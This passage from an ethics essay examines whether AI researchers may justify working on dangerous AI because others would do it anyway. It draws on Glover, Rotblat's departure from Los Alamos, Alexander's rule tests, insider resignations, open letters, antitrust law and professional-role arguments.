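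Glover's example of bandits robbing villagers doesn't answer a researcher whom the company would replace. If another bandit took the place of anyone who stayed home, the villagers would gain nothing. For such cases, Glover considers the other effects of refusing. A scientist who cares about the public good and turns down a weapons job may find something more useful to do, whereas the person who takes the job might have done nothing useful elsewhere. A principled refusal can also make colleagues think less of the field, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite.

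Taking the job can also change the person who takes it. Glover imagines a scientist who takes the job but plans to work as slowly as he can without getting fired. He would have to deceive his colleagues every day, and people find it hard to confine that much dishonesty to one part of their lives.

Some of these effects reinforce themselves, in processes Glover calls spirals. For example, when people start to sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. One resignation from an AI company might make the next one easier. Nobody can predict how many resignations it would take to start a spiral, but the researcher should consider the possibility that her own would help.

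Glover doesn't think such effects always decide the matter. If an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects has weighed all these effects and still finds that refusing would do no good, Glover would let him take the job. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. People who follow it avoid doing wrong themselves, but others may suffer as a result. Glover thinks we can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot one villager to save others and still believe he should have done it.

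Finally, he concludes that when the argument succeeds, people sometimes shouldn't say so in public, because too many others would misuse it. This is a large concession for a professional norm, since colleagues can't hold one another to a rule with secret exceptions. Even if replaceability excuses a few people, a code could hardly list it as an excuse.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat started experiments in Liverpool in late 1939 on whether an atomic bomb was feasible. He feared that Germany would build one, and thought that Hitler might not use it if the Allies could retaliate. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said this argument had enabled him "to still my conscience". It was a version of the replaceability argument applied to countries, which assumed that someone would build the bomb and that Germany was a far worse candidate than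 the Allies.

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. That March, over dinner, the project's director, General Leslie Groves, said that its whole purpose was to subdue the Russians. This shocked Rotblat, but he told a writer for The New York Review of Books that it wasn't why he left. In November James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, told him that intelligence reports indicated the Germans weren't working on a bomb. Rotblat immediately asked to go home. A history published by the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information describes him as the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons.

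Rotblat's departure made no visible difference to the bomb. The Americans tested one in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. His departure was also unlikely to start a spiral, because the authorities let him go only on condition that he didn't discuss his reasons. He first explained them fully four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). But leaving freed him to spend the rest of his life working with scientists from many countries to abolish nuclear weapons, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

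Rotblat treated "they would be worse" as a claim about Germany that could turn out to be false, and he left the Manhattan Project when it did. Anyone who joins an AI company because its rivals are more reckless could treat that reason the same way by writing down, before starting, what evidence would make them leave.

### Alexander's search for a binding rule

Perhaps some work is wrong whatever its expected consequences. In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), Scott Alexander looks for a test of which rules people should follow regardless of consequences. His clearest example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Someone always thinks that a leader's policies are deadly enough to justify murder, so without the rule every leader would face constant attempts. Even a person who has correctly predicted that a killing would do good should hold back, because far more people believe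 they can make such predictions than can.

Alexander tries three tests and finds a problem with each:

| Test | Problem |
|---|---|
| Act as if everyone would follow your rule | Ukraine would have to abolish its army, since the world would be better if every country did |
| Don't be the first to break a norm that generally works | A blogger could exaggerate a good charity's merits, since many people already mislead readers online |
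| Don't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has failed and keeping it would leave you cooperating with an enemy who doesn't | It sets no clear limit: a blogger who loses 10% of his subscribers to less honest rivals might claim the exception |

He prefers the third test, which lets Ukraine keep its army but forbids the exaggeration. He then concludes that people who want to reduce the danger from AI may support the more responsible companies. Tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies and investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars, so supporting them no longer breaks any working norm. He also knows of no group that is holding back from helping the least responsible companies and would feel betrayed. He thinks the other side of the dispute, which wants a pause, may likewise campaign for one through mass politics.

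But Alexander notices that the same reasoning would excuse someone who became a concentration camp guard because he expected to be only 90% as brutal as his average coworker. He thinks that ruling this out would mean acting as if everyone would follow your rule even though you know they won't, which would again require Ukraine to disarm, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

The trouble seems to be that he reaches his verdict by asking whether the norm is already broken. That is the second test, which he had found too weak to restrain a blogger. The third test does exclude the guard. Ukraine may keep its army because a neighbour would invade without it, but the other guards aren't attacking the man who turns down the job, and he loses nothing to them by refusing. The prisoners may suffer slightly more if he refuses, but a binding rule is supposed to hold even then.

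AI companies fall somewhere between these cases. A careful company that stops may lose to a reckless one, as a disarmed country may lose to an invader. But an army defends the people who pay for it, while a race between AI companies endangers outsiders whoever wins. In Alexander's own example, one company's product has a 90% chance of disaster and another's has 80%. Helping the second company looks much more like taking the guard's job than serving in an army. The reply that only someone who believes in the danger can break such a rule helps little here, because people who join a company to make it safer usually do believe in it.

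### Joining and resigning

Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that safety researchers shouldn't work at the leading AI companies. The researchers can't keep up with the engineers who are making the systems more complex, and their methods for inspecting and steering models also help turn those models into products. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work. A respected safety team also helps a company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

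The last point makes "my replacement would be worse" a reason not to take the job, because a worse replacement would make the company look less trustworthy. Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take these jobs. He also thinks it is misleading to treat the choice as an individual one. If the organisations that give career advice stopped recommending such jobs, a whole community would notice that something was wrong.

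A commenter argued the opposite, that whoever took the job instead would probably be less skilled and care less about safety, while the company would still advertise its safety team. The commenter added that organisations tend to adopt the beliefs of the people in them, so a company would become less worried if worried people refused to work there. The commenter would even recommend jobs building more capable models, since managers can easily dismiss a safety specialist's fears but may listen to an engineer's. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Ellen had criticised, replied that working at these companies can be the best step for some people, even in roles unrelated to safety, but it also advises "an enormous amount of care".

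People who know the companies well still reach different conclusions. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) explains why he was joining the company to help design the character of its model Claude. He thought, with some uncertainty, that this might be the most useful thing he could do, although he considered the existential risk substantial and supported restraint in building more capable systems. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see his Anthropic shares fall, but admitted that the shares might still distort his judgement. A reader reasonably asked why someone whose work might show that a release was unsafe should own shares at all.

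In February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. VKTR, a technology news site, quotes a statement that mentions the risk of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and says there is a lot of work to do. The same month, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, warning that "the world is in peril". CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) reports that Sharma didn't say exactly why he resigned, but wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions.

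Jacob Coxon spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a resignation statement that September, Coxon accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Coxon thought both employers cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

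These statements are good evidence of what thoughtful insiders believe, but they can't show whether staying or leaving does more to reduce the risk. Outsiders can see the publicity that a resignation attracts, but they usually can't see when someone inside talks her managers out of a dangerous plan.

Researchers who stay at a company can influence it, as when Saunders and several colleagues got OpenAI to promise not to release high-risk models unless it could reduce the danger. But an employee's influence depends partly on whether she would ever refuse. If her managers know that she will approve anything to avoid being replaced by someone worse, they have little reason to make concessions. The "worse replacement" argument may therefore justify taking a job at an AI company, but someone who also uses it to justify every later approval loses much of the influence that justified taking the job.

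### Refusing together

The first premise of the replaceability argument is that someone else will do the work, but possible replacements can make it false by refusing too. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says that Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter, under the slogan "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist the pressure and, in effect, not to replace Anthropic.

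A larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 (reprinted in full in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories warn that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results, and they ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control its pace. They include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI.

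The letter's signatories asked only for the means to carry out a slowdown later. They didn't ask for one now, and none of them promised to refuse anything. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the wording was too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, the authorities would close it immediately. He is right that the letter falls far short of what engineers would do, but fewer of the people who run these companies would probably have signed a stronger text.

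Many signatories seem to accept the replaceability argument as applied to their own companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signature list from the first day, includes 70 comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that it can't be done unless everyone does it. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in similar terms.

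The letter may still make refusal easier. Jeff Klingner, also of Google, thought that companies could coordinate once people at every company, in China as well as the United States, can see that the others want to slow down too. That would help in an assurance game, where each company prefers to be careful as long as the others are, but it wouldn't be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

The signatories are also few. By a rough estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts, they made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Even if every signatory at these companies refused to work on a release, about 96% of the staff counted here would remain. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 signed anonymously, so some of them might be reluctant to refuse openly.

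A conditional pledge would challenge the first premise more directly. Researchers could promise to refuse a certain kind of release once, say, two thirds of the people qualified to approve it had made the same promise. Nobody who signed would have to refuse alone, and replacements would be scarce once the pledge took effect. The pledge would need a trigger that didn't depend on each person's own view of the risk. Whoever drafted it would also need legal advice, because several signatories of the July letter mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle.

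### Whether US law would allow a professional ban

American courts treat many agreements between competitors as illegal without considering their benefits, usually including agreements not to make certain products. They judge some other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation* argues that a professional rule against building unsafe AI might be judged this way.

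The argument starts from a 1975 case about lawyers' fees, in which the Supreme Court struck down a minimum price list but remarked that it would be unrealistic to treat professions exactly like other businesses. In 1999 the Court required a fuller analysis of a dental association's limits on advertising, because patients find it hard to check what dentists tell them. From these and other cases, the paper derives three conditions: a professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect prices or output, and it must correct a market failure.

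A ban on unsafe AI might meet these conditions. An existing or new society of AI engineers could adopt it. The ban would prohibit a defective product without fixing prices, and engineers know much better than their customers whether a system is safe.

However, the benefits have to go to the customers. The danger to everyone else doesn't count as the relevant market failure, although it is the main reason for the deployment norm. The society would have to defend its rule as protection for the people who buy the model, and say little about the other people a catastrophe would kill. Its case would also be stronger if the engineers had nothing to gain from the rule, but many of them own shares in companies that might benefit if a rival's model failed the test.

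The paper claims only that there is a "colorable argument", or a plausible one, for the rule of reason, and researchers could win that argument but still lose the case. One of the argument's best precedents is a 1983 decision about the American Medical Association, which had told doctors not to associate professionally with chiropractors on the grounds that chiropractic was unscientific. The appeals court allowed the association a fuller hearing, but in 1987 a judge found that it had broken the law. AI researchers would be much safer if Congress authorised their agreement, which is one reason for them to take their request to the government.

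### What consent, role and consequences imply

Until the law or a pledge changes what other people will do, the researcher has to decide by herself. If the deployment norm rests on consent, she isn't excused for approving a release because someone else would have approved it. A burglar doesn't have the owner's permission just because another burglar would have broken in. Similarly, people who haven't agreed to bear the risk of a release have a complaint against whoever approves it.

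Consent may also explain why Jim's case seems different from George's. In Williams's story the villagers are begging Jim to accept the captain's offer, so the people he might wrong want him to take part. Nobody threatened by the weapons has asked George to work on them. If asked, the public might well want a careful person to test dangerous models, but that wouldn't mean they agreed that she may release one.

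A professional role rules out the excuse for a different reason. An engineer who seals an unsafe design can't defend herself by saying that a colleague would have sealed it, because her seal means that she has found the design safe. The executioner Sanson could have said that Paris would easily replace him, but Applbaum would presumably find that no more convincing than an appeal to the duties of the office. But roles can also give people a reason to stay. A lifeguard who resigns in protest over a dangerous beach leaves the swimmers unwatched, so she should at least make sure that someone knows about the danger. Likewise, a researcher who leaves should first report what she knows.

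The argument that others would do the work anyway is strongest when judged by consequences, since Glover accepts it for single acts when there are no side effects left to consider. It is much weaker as part of a rule. Suppose the norm had an exception for releases that someone else would approve anyway, and two researchers both think a release is too dangerous. If each expects the other to approve it, the exception excuses them both, and the model is released although neither wanted it to be. Without the exception, both would refuse.

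The fact that a rival will release a dangerous model is no reason to release a second one, unless the second would make people safer, for example by helping them defend themselves against the first. This is true even when the rival is a foreign company that doesn't accept the norm, although an exception to the norm is more tempting then. The researcher would need evidence that her model could make people safer, and her company's fear of losing customers to the rival isn't such evidence.
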